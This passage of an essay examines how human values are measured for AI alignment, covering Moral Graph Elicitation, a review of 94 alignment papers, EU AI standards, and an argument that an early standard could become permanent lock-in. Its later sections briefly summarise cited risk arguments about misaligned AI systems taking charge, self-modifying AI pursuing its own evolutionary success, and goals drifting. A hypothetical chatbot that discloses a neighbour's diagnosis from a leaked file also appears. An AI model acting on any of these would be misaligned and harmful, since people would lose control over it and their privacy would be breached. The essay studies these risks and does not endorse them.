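None of these methods records why someone holds a value. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman therefore asked people for their reasons. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter beyond practical convenience. When you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you want it to be open, but you value a place where the two of you can talk intimately.

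Their method, called Moral Graph Elicitation, works as follows:

1. A participant reads a message to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what a good reply should pay attention to, and summarises the answer on a "values card".
3. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation.
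4. The researchers combine these judgements into a moral graph, a network in which each link runs from one value to another that participants considered wiser in that context.

One criterion from the study is whether the reply encourages the girl to make her own choice without pushing any agenda. Another is whether it helps her find people with more life experience to talk to. A supporter of abortion rights might offer the first, and a religious conservative the second. Their political slogans contradict each other, but a chatbot could meet both criteria in the same reply.

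Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people experts.

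These results are encouraging for a first trial, but they show that participants were satisfied, not that the graph captured their values. A language model conducted the interviews and wrote the cards, so its habits of phrasing may have made people's values look more compatible than they are. People also disagree about what "wiser" means, and a sample from Iran or Sweden might have produced a different graph. Klingefjord and colleagues left the last step, training a model on a moral graph, to later work.

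They later joined a larger group to generalise the idea. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for "thick models of value", which would give AI systems a structured account of what people care about and why. The paper objects to preferences because a ranking doesn't show the reasons behind it. For example, someone may put her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. It also objects to principles written as plain text, because the text doesn't distinguish a value from a slogan. With a thick model, an assistant could record that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible. If she asked for help with her health, the assistant might infer that she wanted vitality and joy and had little interest in living as long as possible.

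Edelman and colleagues want thick models to distinguish lasting values from addictions and fads. They also want the models to distinguish changes of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation. They say this imposes no particular view of the good life, and compare it to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer who classifies six hours a day of video games as an addiction has made a judgement about the good life, and some players would reject that judgement after any amount of reflection. Developers who use preference data avoid making it by counting every choice, including compulsive ones. The group concedes in its summary that thick models are "still mostly theoretical".

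### What 94 papers meant by "values"

Preference comparisons dominate the most cited research. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) began with four influential papers, published between 2017 and 2022, on training AI systems with human feedback. These included Askell's proposal of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and a paper describing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four and sorted them by number of citations. They dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a set of questions about it.

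| Finding | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% | 75% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Did not say which people's values they meant | 91% | 80% |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51% |
| Described values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% |
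| Used human raters but did not say how many | 77% of those papers | 64% |

Utility maximisation means training a system to score as high as possible on a single measure of what people want. Only 9 per cent of the papers based values on principles, and 3 per cent gave what Smart and colleagues call a thick description, which describes values in the context of the lives of the people who hold them. Papers that reported the number of raters usually had fewer than 100, although one project had 13,000.

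Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Annotators mostly agreed on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but they agreed only about half the time on whether it treated values as static. That is little better than chance, so the 53 per cent figure is weak evidence. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70 per cent. They also report that 77 per cent of papers with human raters didn't give the number of raters, and that 29 papers did. If those 29 were the other 23 per cent, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The 77 per cent figure is therefore doubtful, though most papers evidently gave no number.

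The choice of starting papers also shaped the results. All four concern training with human feedback, so the papers that cite them will tend to use preferences. A search that started from Schwartz's work would have found different papers. Smart and colleagues say it is unsurprising that most of the sample maximises utility, because the standard training method does. Sorting by citations favoured older and better-known work, and stopping at 2024 left out most recent research on values surveys and agents. The review therefore describes an influential line of research well, but its percentages don't apply to everyone who studies AI and values.

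Researchers sometimes have a good reason to leave values undefined. In one paper in the sample, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that there was "no need to solve human values" before making a very capable AI system safe enough to avoid catastrophe. This is reasonable up to a point, since people who disagree about how to weigh autonomy against social ties can agree that they don't want a catastrophe. But it gives no guidance on the many ordinary questions they would answer differently. The InstructGPT paper was unusually frank about this limit, saying that the method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

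Smart and colleagues also found that researchers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and faster. Some researchers defended this by calling people unreliable judges of their own preferences. Many papers reused Anthropic's public dataset of preferences or adopted "helpful, honest and harmless" as their guiding principles. If a new model learns from another model's judgements based on an earlier dataset, the original raters' opinions can spread without anybody asking new people.

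The review calls for a wider debate before such practices "ossify". Hegemann and colleagues cite the same review but argue that researchers need a validated questionnaire now, while evaluation methods are still forming, so that they can compare results. Both groups of researchers believe early choices will matter, but adopting a common questionnaire now would make some of those choices before the debate has taken place.

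### Benchmarks for human flourishing

Some researchers score AI systems directly on whether they help people live well. In 2025 a team from Gloo, an American technology company that works with churches, introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. Its 1,229 questions cover seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. All but the last match a measure of flourishing by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard. The best of the 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100, and faith was among the areas where models did worst.

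The team combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, which a low score in one area pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Suppose a chatbot scores 90 in six areas and 30 in faith. Its geometric mean is about 77, compared with an ordinary average of 81. If faith were not on the list, it would score 90. A religious user may think a chatbot that answers poorly about faith has failed her in something essential, while an atheist may consider the missing 13 points irrelevant. The benchmark is built on the view that faith is part of flourishing for everyone, and the overall score makes sense only to people who share that view.

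### Whether a benchmark can describe without judging

Edelman and colleagues point out that researchers must define a value before measuring it even when they use preferences, which look like the most neutral data. A researcher could show people infinitely many pairs of options, so she must choose a few. To find out if someone has integrity, she might ask about telling a painful truth or keeping a difficult promise, but to pick those questions she must already have an idea of what integrity is. Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Luccioni have argued that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), LaCroix extends the criticism to alignment itself, arguing that calling a system aligned makes no sense without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. A system could work exactly as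 its owner intended and still harm the people it makes decisions about.

Johnson replies that a benchmark can describe values without prescribing any. Suppose a survey asks people whether freedom or security matters more. In one country 70 per cent choose freedom, in another 30 per cent do, and a model chooses freedom with a probability of 60 per cent. Johnson measures the distance between two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the share of people who give an answer and q is the model's probability of giving it. The model's distance is about 0.02 from the first country and 0.18 from the second. The model therefore resembles the first country more, and someone from either country can accept this without agreeing that the first country is right.

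This answers the charge that every benchmark must say which values are correct, but researchers still have to decide beforehand what to ask. Johnson acknowledges this and recommends that researchers state their assumptions and check how much the results depend on wording. Her own findings show why, since the country a model most resembled changed from one question to the next.

A developer also has to turn the description into a product. If the same chatbot serves both countries, its maker must choose how it will talk about freedom and security, or let users choose, and the two distances don't show which option is best. Johnson hopes that descriptive results will help different groups decide how to adjust and govern AI models. Those groups will find it easier to discuss the values that a survey covers than those it omits. For example, none of the ten questions behind the World Values Survey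 map is about privacy, although privacy ranked at or near the bottom for all 14 models when Dong and colleagues tested them on a longer list of everyday values.

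## How one AI measure could become the standard

No AI measure of human values yet has the standing that GDP has among economic statistics. One could gain that standing if researchers kept reusing it out of habit, if companies and their customers adopted it, or if a law referred to it. The legal route is the most developed. In October 2026 the European Union (EU) gave its first AI standard a formal role in the law, although that standard covers how companies manage quality and doesn't measure values.

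### Reuse by researchers

Researchers who use the same dataset can compare their results, so each reuse gives the next team more reason to choose it. Many of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed used Anthropic's public preference dataset. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch and colleagues, found the same habit in earlier machine-learning research. From 2015 to 2020, people working on the same task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets.

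But benchmarks often don't last long. In 2018 researchers released GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. AI models passed its human baseline in little more than a year, and its creators released a harder version. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that new benchmarks constantly appear and that there is little agreement about which to use for what.

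Researchers abandon tests of skill mainly because models master them. A measure of values need not become obsolete in this way. For example, a test of which country's survey answers a model most resembles is just as informative when the model becomes more capable. Researchers' abandonment of GLUE is therefore weak evidence that they would soon drop a popular measure of values. So far they share some methods, such as asking raters to choose between two answers, but have not settled on one benchmark for values.

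### Adoption by companies and buyers

Companies have mostly been slow to adopt formal AI standards. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models. They chose people with varied roles, including people who write standards, work for competing organisations, or use standards in government or business. This was a good way to collect different views, but it can't show how common each view is.

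The interviewees thought international standards could help make language models fairer, but said few companies used them. The main exception was ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, which companies such as Anthropic had begun to adopt. Documents from ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, compete with guidance and benchmarks from business groups and government institutes, and some interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certificates were also less attractive because a company might update its model soon after getting one.

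In some industries a few large customers, such as Walmart, can make their suppliers follow a standard. AI companies sell to so many industries that few customers have this power, but a national government might. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order did not prescribe a test. If agencies settled on one, companies seeking federal contracts would have a strong reason to score well on it, and would have to accept its designers' view of what neutrality requires.

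Roberts and Ziosi also asked who writes the standards. The ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, each with one vote, and 25 observers. But large technology companies can place experts on several national committees, and poorer countries often abstain because they lack the people to follow the work. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company experts who work 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Attempts to include more people had slowed the work further because newcomers reopened questions the others had almost agreed on.

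Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should write general procedures for well-understood problems and leave detailed tests to faster organisations, such as the industry group MLCommons and the government AI safety institutes. This should be faster, since an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, but it could also move the most contested choices to organisations with fewer rules about whom to consult.

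### Evaluations presented as standards

Abdu and Jacobs think that something like this is already happening. They follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in defining a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. With AI, a company or research group often publishes an evaluation first, and politicians and companies then talk about it as if it were an agreed standard.

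Their essay calls this the "standards metaphor". One of their examples is the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Evaluations are central to its work. Another example is the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes AI benchmarks and has described them as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". OpenAI has cited its own evaluations as evidence that it leads on safety in areas such as child protection and elections.

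The objection is partly about who decides. A standards body has procedures, however imperfect, for hearing opposing views and balancing interests, but a company that designs an evaluation of its own product can skip them. The company also gains a reputation for expertise in whatever the evaluation is meant to measure, so questions about privacy or fairness pass from specialists in those subjects to AI engineers.

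Abdu and Jacobs support this with selected examples, which show that people talk about evaluations this way but not how often such talk changes policy. Their contrast is also weakened by their acknowledgment that, since about the 1980s, groups of companies have written standards among themselves to avoid slower public procedures. And if companies can pick whichever evaluation suits them, as the essay says, no single evaluation has yet become entrenched. A government could entrench one by writing it into a law or a contract, and might then assume that somebody had already deliberated over it. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on standards before anyone designs the evaluations, with representatives of the public interest involved in both processes.

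### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, but states many of its requirements in general terms. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example. The details come from harmonised standards, which private organisations write at the European Commission's request. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, traces this approach to the 1980s, when the EU wanted product rules that could keep up with industry. It works as follows:

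1. The Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a particular requirement.
2. A committee of experts drafts it. National standards organisations and others can comment during a stage called the Enquiry, which a formal vote normally follows.
3. The Commission checks that the finished standard accurately reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

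After the last step, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then show in detail how their own method satisfies the law (Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, 2024, *Governing Through Standards*). A voluntary standard can therefore become the normal choice because it is the safest and cheapest.

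The standards are more than a year late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. It then extended the deadline to August 2025 according to the briefing, or August 2026 according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for most of the standards.

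CEN-CENELEC published EN 18286, the first of the standards, in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI, including their governance and documentation. The standard gained its legal role on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The other standards were still in development that month.

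Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready.

CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to shorten their procedure to save time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if a draft's Enquiry has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. They called the change exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that the drafts on this fast track concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that critics think the change weakens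 the principle of consensus. Someone who objects to how a draft defines bias may therefore have to wait for the second edition, and by then companies may have built their systems around the first.

In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the writing of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

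The models behind chatbots are further from having a legal standard. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission refers companies to a code of practice, but companies that follow it are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

### The questions left to standards bodies

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, examines the value judgements that a standards body would have to make under the Commission's original proposal for the Act. The final law differs in places, but many of his questions still apply. He asks which risks a company has to look for, and whether these include risks to communities as well as individuals. A system can harm people by denying them a loan or by stereotyping them, and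 a standard could cover one kind of harm and leave out the other. Somebody must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Even accuracy involves a choice of this kind. Suppose nine out of ten job applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B, and an employer can buy either of two screening tools.

| | Correct for group A | Correct for group B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
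| Tool X | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Tool Y | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Only Tool X passes a standard that requires 88 per cent accuracy overall, and only Tool Y passes one that requires 85 per cent for every group. Engineers can measure all six figures, but they can't work out from those figures whether to accept more mistakes in total to treat the two groups alike.

Goodman says the EU's method worked well for toys and explosives, where the main danger was physical injury. AI systems also threaten fundamental rights, which are harder to turn into criteria that an inspector can check. For example, a medical AI tool should work for all patients, but developers may have to collect more sensitive data from minorities to achieve this. Goodman uses Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's phrase "hard normative question" to describe how much privacy those patients should give up. He expected the standards bodies to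 leave most such questions unanswered.

If Goodman is right, the standards may not entrench much, because each company will answer the questions for itself. Veale sees a drawback in this, because a standard that let companies decide how unsure a system must be before it warns its user would hardly be a standard, though one that set the threshold would impose a value judgement.

### Standards for a process and standards for a score

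*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) distinguishes standards that prescribe a procedure from standards that prescribe a result. IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, prescribes a procedure. Under it, a team designing a product identifies the people the product will affect, finds out which values are at stake, ranks them, and turns the ranking into design requirements. Two teams could both comply even if one ranked autonomy first and the other ranked social ties first.

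The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. If an employer accepts 50 of 100 male applicants, accepting fewer than 40 of 100 women may indicate discrimination, because the women's rate would be below four-fifths of the men's. The rule reflects the view that fairness requires groups to have similar success rates, but that a gap of up to a fifth is tolerable. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain, because British equality law is different.

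| Standard | What it fixes | Can companies with opposite priorities both comply? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Steps for finding and ranking values | Yes |
| EN 18286 | How a company manages quality | Probably, within the law |
| Four-fifths rule | The lowest acceptable ratio between groups | Only if both meet the ratio |
| A hypothetical index with a weight of 0.7 on autonomy | The ranking of values itself | No, if they must use its ranking |

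A standard that fixes a score or a weight could directly entrench a conception of the good, while one that sets a process is more likely to entrench a way of making decisions. For instance, if the process lets managers approve the final ranking of values, they may keep that power even though the ranking changes from product to product.

A process standard could also bring a score into general use indirectly. Roberts and Ziosi expect that general standards for advanced AI will need more detailed specifications, and suggest that MLCommons's benchmarks could provide them. One of these benchmarks, AILuminate, covers 12 types of hazard. Suppose a standard requires companies to test for harm but doesn't name a test. Auditors would want one they already knew and could use to compare clients. If most of them chose the same benchmark, companies would have to take its list of harms seriously, even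 though no legislator or standards committee had approved it. There is no sign yet that this has happened with a measure of values.

Schiff says process standards can become box-ticking. A company can hold the required consultation, file the report and still build what it had already planned. He favours numbers where they suit the subject, as with carbon emissions, and structured assessments where people need to exercise judgement. IEEE 7010, a 2020 standard for assessing how AI affects human well-being, takes the second approach.

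### Hundreds of overlapping documents

The large number of AI standards seems to be the best evidence that no single one is about to become dominant. Schiff analysed 517 entries in a database run by the AI Standards Hub in Britain. ISO/IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each accounted for more than 50 of them. He attributes the number partly to poor coordination and partly to governments and companies that want to lead the field. He warns that organisations may struggle to tell which standards are good.

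The total overstates how much these standards compete. The database sometimes lists several versions of one standard, and it includes unfinished drafts. It also covers subjects ranging from speech recognition to the safety of automated vehicles. A standard for medical software does not compete with one for AI terminology, and neither is a candidate for measuring human values. A count that showed how open the field is would have to include only documents that could serve the same purpose.

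Differences between countries are a stronger obstacle. In its AI plan of July 2025, the US government says it wants international rules that "reflect American values", while the EU wants standards that respect its own values. Roberts and Ziosi report that European bodies will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but others were not good enough for the AI Act. International bodies often avoid the disagreement. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas found that an ISO/IEC report on ethical concerns gives organisations questions to consider rather than recommending a particular set of values.

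Still, a field with many options can narrow, as it does in Arthur's model once one option gets far enough ahead. A company that sells AI systems in many countries might follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere to avoid making several versions. Scholars call this the Brussels effect because EU rules have sometimes spread this way, but Roberts and Ziosi think it is unclear whether the AI standards will too. A measure could also dominate within Europe while other regions used something else.

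### What rival measures may have in common

Competing measures can still rest on the same assumption, just as rival typewriter makers came to sell the same QWERTY keyboard. In AI research, that assumption might be that people's values are the same as their preferences. About four-fifths of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed used preferences as a stand-in for values, although the review concentrated on a line of research where this is common.

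Suppose three laboratories build separate benchmarks, each with its own raters. All three show the raters a conversation in which a user asks why her neighbour has been in hospital. One answer reveals the neighbour's diagnosis, which the chatbot found in a leaked file, and the other declines to. If 60, 65 and 70 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, all three benchmarks rank it higher. But all three count the choices of people who had nothing to lose, so the matching results are not independent confirmation that the answer is better. Under a measure based on a right to medical privacy, the first answer would fail however many people liked it. A developer who only switched among the three benchmarks would never discover this disagreement.

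Shared assumptions can also spread through the standards themselves. Roberts and Ziosi note that an ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special kind of accuracy problem and doesn't deal directly with fairness. This approach can work when there is a correct answer to compare with, as when a system identifies a tumour, but it is less suitable for deciding who deserves a loan or a university place. Many of the European standards draw on ISO/IEC documents, so two standards bodies could publish separate texts that share this view of bias.

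Preferences dominate only one influential part of the field, mainly the training of chatbots. The AI Act starts from fundamental rights, which protect people even when a majority would prefer otherwise. IEEE 7000 asks designers to consider duties and virtues as well as good and bad consequences, and some newer research methods record people's reasons instead of their choices. Preferences could still enter these other parts of the field through the tests. If a company had to show that its chatbot respected privacy, and did so by asking raters which answers they liked best, it would be measuring preferences again.

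## The argument from an early standard to lasting lock-in

Competing AI measures may share an assumption even if none of them becomes the standard, and an early choice of this kind could in theory end up fixing values for good. The argument that it might has six premises:

1. Researchers, companies or governments will soon widely adopt one protocol for measuring human values, or several protocols that share one assumption.
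2. That protocol or assumption will embody a contested conception of the good.
3. Its users will find it hard to replace.
4. It will shape what people and AI systems value.
5. Advanced AI could turn this temporary entrenchment into indefinite lock-in.
6. Such lock-in would be worse in expectation (averaged over the possible outcomes, according to their probability) than leaving the matter open.

No single work appears to defend the whole argument, but different people have defended parts of it. Smart and colleagues worry that AI researchers are settling on a shared assumption, and LaCroix argues that any usable measure of alignment involves contested judgements. Arthur and David explain how early choices become entrenched, while Nguyen, and Qiu and colleagues, describe how measures and AI systems change what people think and value. MacAskill, and Finnveden and colleagues, defend the step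 to indefinite lock-in, though MacAskill also argues that such lock-in would usually be a mistake.

LaCroix comes closest to connecting several of the steps. When one kind of model does well on a popular benchmark, researchers have a reason to keep improving that kind, which makes it more dominant. Developers may also retrain models on data that earlier models have influenced. LaCroix thinks the value judgements in the benchmark can then seem "natural or inevitable", although people could have chosen differently. LaCroix doesn't claim this would last indefinitely.

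### A shared assumption and a contested good

The first premise is more plausible for a shared assumption than for a protocol, because AI standards are so fragmented that no single protocol is likely to dominate soon. The best candidate is the assumption that people's preferences adequately represent their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds this assumption throughout alignment research and argues against it, partly because people can't always compare their values on a single scale. Such criticism is a reason to doubt that the assumption will stay dominant.

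Defenders of the argument who rely on a shared assumption reach a weaker conclusion. Three companies that all measure preferences can still weigh autonomy differently, and a system built to satisfy preferences will behave differently when people's preferences change. Locking in the assumption would therefore determine much less than locking in a weight of 0.7 on autonomy. A single protocol would determine more but is less likely to spread.

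The second premise is the safest of the six. LaCroix points out that if "human values" means what everyone prefers, there are hardly any, because people want conflicting things. Nearly everyone accepts justice and welfare, but these are too general to train a system on, and anyone who makes them specific takes a side. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly treats which values to give an AI system as a moral question, separate from the technical question of how to build them in.

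Some engineers have hoped to avoid the moral question. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper that describes its training method as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. That may be true of the method, but the feedback has to come from somebody, and the system will learn that person's view. A standard could avoid most controversy by covering only a few things, such as refusing to help with mass murder, but it would then measure little of what people value.

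### Entrenchment and its effect on values

The British health-state values and the US poverty line support the third premise over decades, but NICE eventually replaced the British values and the Census Bureau now supplements the poverty line. These cases show that replacing a standard can be slow and expensive, not that it is impossible. AI developers may also find replacement easier than statistical agencies do, since developers release new models often and could change the measure each time.

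The fourth premise is true of AI systems almost by design, because developers train them to score well on the chosen measure. *Position* (2024), a paper on building AI for people with different values, gives evidence that standard alignment training may make a model's answers less varied than those of the population it is supposed to reflect. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that current methods ignore how values change over time, which makes lock-in more likely.

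People may also come to pursue the measure itself, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes and as the law-school applicants seem to have done. But the evidence that AI systems narrow people's values is still weak. A measure can also confirm itself without changing anyone's values. LaCroix gives the example of police who use past arrests to predict crime. They send more officers to the places with the most arrests, make more arrests there, and add those arrests to the data for the next prediction.

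The argument could survive without this premise. An AGI with enough power could enforce a standard that nobody had come to believe in.

### From decades to millions of years

There is no confirmed historical case of indefinite lock-in, so examples can't support the fifth premise. The lack of examples doesn't refute it, because no earlier regime had AGI. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AGI could guard against whatever brought down those regimes.

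They claim only that this is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution with goals its founders couldn't later change. MacAskill thinks lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely this century, but he also says he is "not confident" that the events he describes will occur. Feasibility is enough to support the premise that advanced AI could produce lock-in, but how worried to be also depends on whether someone would do it.

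Some people probably would try, since rulers have often used force to eliminate rival values. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade ran from 1209 to 1229 and killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a less sinister motive. If AGI greatly speeds up technology and politics, leaders could live through several lifetimes' worth of wars and shifts in power within a few years. They might need far more stable institutions to keep their positions and stay alive. Once they had set up central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on AI systems, making the arrangement last much longer might take little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues concede that each further gain in stability might instead take more effort than the last. They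 also think values might settle down without much deliberate effort if people stopped ageing, no important technologies remained to be invented, and AI systems were equally capable whatever their goals.

Competition could prevent any of this from lasting. One reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay for Forethought's newsletter, replied that several immortal AI institutions with conflicting values might go on fighting, and that natural selection would keep changing which values survived. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes how AI systems that can rewrite their own code could come to value only their own evolutionary success. Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution or an agreement among most major powers, and they consider agreement a much bigger obstacle than cost. Someone who expects power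 to remain divided therefore has good reason to doubt that assumption.

An AGI's goals might also change. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI systems that keep learning could start to pursue for its own sake something they first pursued only as a means, as a miser does with money. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their proposed checks might not prevent this. They also expect that misaligned systems would probably end up in charge if engineers never learn to control the goals of advanced AI. That outcome might well be lock-in, but it doesn't support this argument because it would not preserve an early standard for measuring human values.

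Critics also doubt MacAskill's broader view that societies are easy to shape at first and become rigid later. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, calls this view contentious. The history of official standards supports both sides. The American psychiatric manual became harder to change as more people relied on it, but statisticians have kept revising the national accounts for more than 70 years.

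Even if lock-in is feasible, it isn't clear why an early standard would be locked in. A government able to fix values for a million years could choose any values it liked, and would have no obvious reason to give autonomy a weight of 0.7 because a statistical agency once did. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests a possible reason. If people don't stop to reflect after they develop powerful AI, "the value systems lying around may be amplified and propagated into the future." An established measure would be available immediately, officials would know how to use it, and rivals might accept it as a compromise because none of them had designed it for the occasion. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

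*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes the bolder claim that values built into government systems around 2026 will become "petrified", and that by 2050 the systems will work against what people have come to want. In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to contest AI decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures are very weak evidence because they come from a model of how institutions might behave, not from observations of real institutions.

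The claim that AGI could lock in some set of values is reasonable but untested. The claim that it would lock in an early measurement standard has much less support and is the weakest part of the argument.

### Whether some values deserve to be fixed

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives the main reason to think that lock-in would be worse than leaving values open. He expects people to make much more moral progress and learn much more about what is possible, so he thinks they should act as if they had "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. He puts the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe at more than 80 per cent, but expects the future after that to be less than a tenth as good as it could be. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* similarly argues that if people had built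 advanced AI in a more prejudiced age, its objectives would have reflected their prejudices.

Critics reply that some values deserve to be locked in. Finnveden and colleagues worry about bad lock-in but think it might be good to secure basic human rights for a very long time. They add that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. Values can also get worse if people leave them open to change. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the values of societies have changed "not always for the better", and competition among AI systems could reduce concern for beauty, pleasure or loved ones without anyone deciding against them.

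MacAskill accepts that refusing to lock in one's values might look "morally reckless", because a fascist regime could later take over. But he points out that a fascist would have the same reason to lock in fascism against communism or liberal democracy. If everyone followed this reasoning, the first group with enough power would fix its values, good or bad. The risk of a later takeover is a good reason for lock-in only if the people in power are right, and people who are wrong usually think they are right too.

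The disagreement depends on how good the locked-in future would be, how bad an open future could become, and how likely people are to use their freedom well. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and that, if values stay open, people reach it with probability p and otherwise get the worst outcome. The table shows how large p must be for leaving values open to be better than locking them in.

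| | Worst open outcome is worth 0 | Worst open outcome is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in future is worth 10 | p above 0.10 | p above 0.55 |
| Locked-in future is worth 60 | p above 0.60 | p above 0.80 |

If the standard is mediocre and there is no risk of disaster, even a small chance of reaching the best future justifies leaving values open. If leaving them open could lead to a terrible future, people need to be fairly confident that they will choose well. But they could permanently prevent the worst outcomes, such as mass torture, and leave everything else open. If this worked, a worst outcome of −100 would become 0, and the required probability in the top row would fall from 0.55 to 0.10.

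This favours fixing a few protections rather than a detailed standard. A ban on torture prevents something nearly everyone considers terrible, but reasonable people disagree about whether autonomy should have a weight of 0.7. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, an institution that resists all change except from a few sources people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection.

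Even a short list of protections carries some risk. MacAskill warns that a world that first committed to a few minimal moral norms could go on to lock in much more. The same process might also favour openness, since Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and exploratory values, but that removing the risk would be better.

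The sixth premise is therefore convincing for a detailed and contested standard if people have a reasonable chance of improving it, but not as a claim about every value.

### Combining the premises

Suppose someone gives each of the five factual premises a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The 0.17 only illustrates the arithmetic, because nobody has measured any of the five probabilities, and other inputs give very different results.

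| Each of the first four premises | Fifth premise | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

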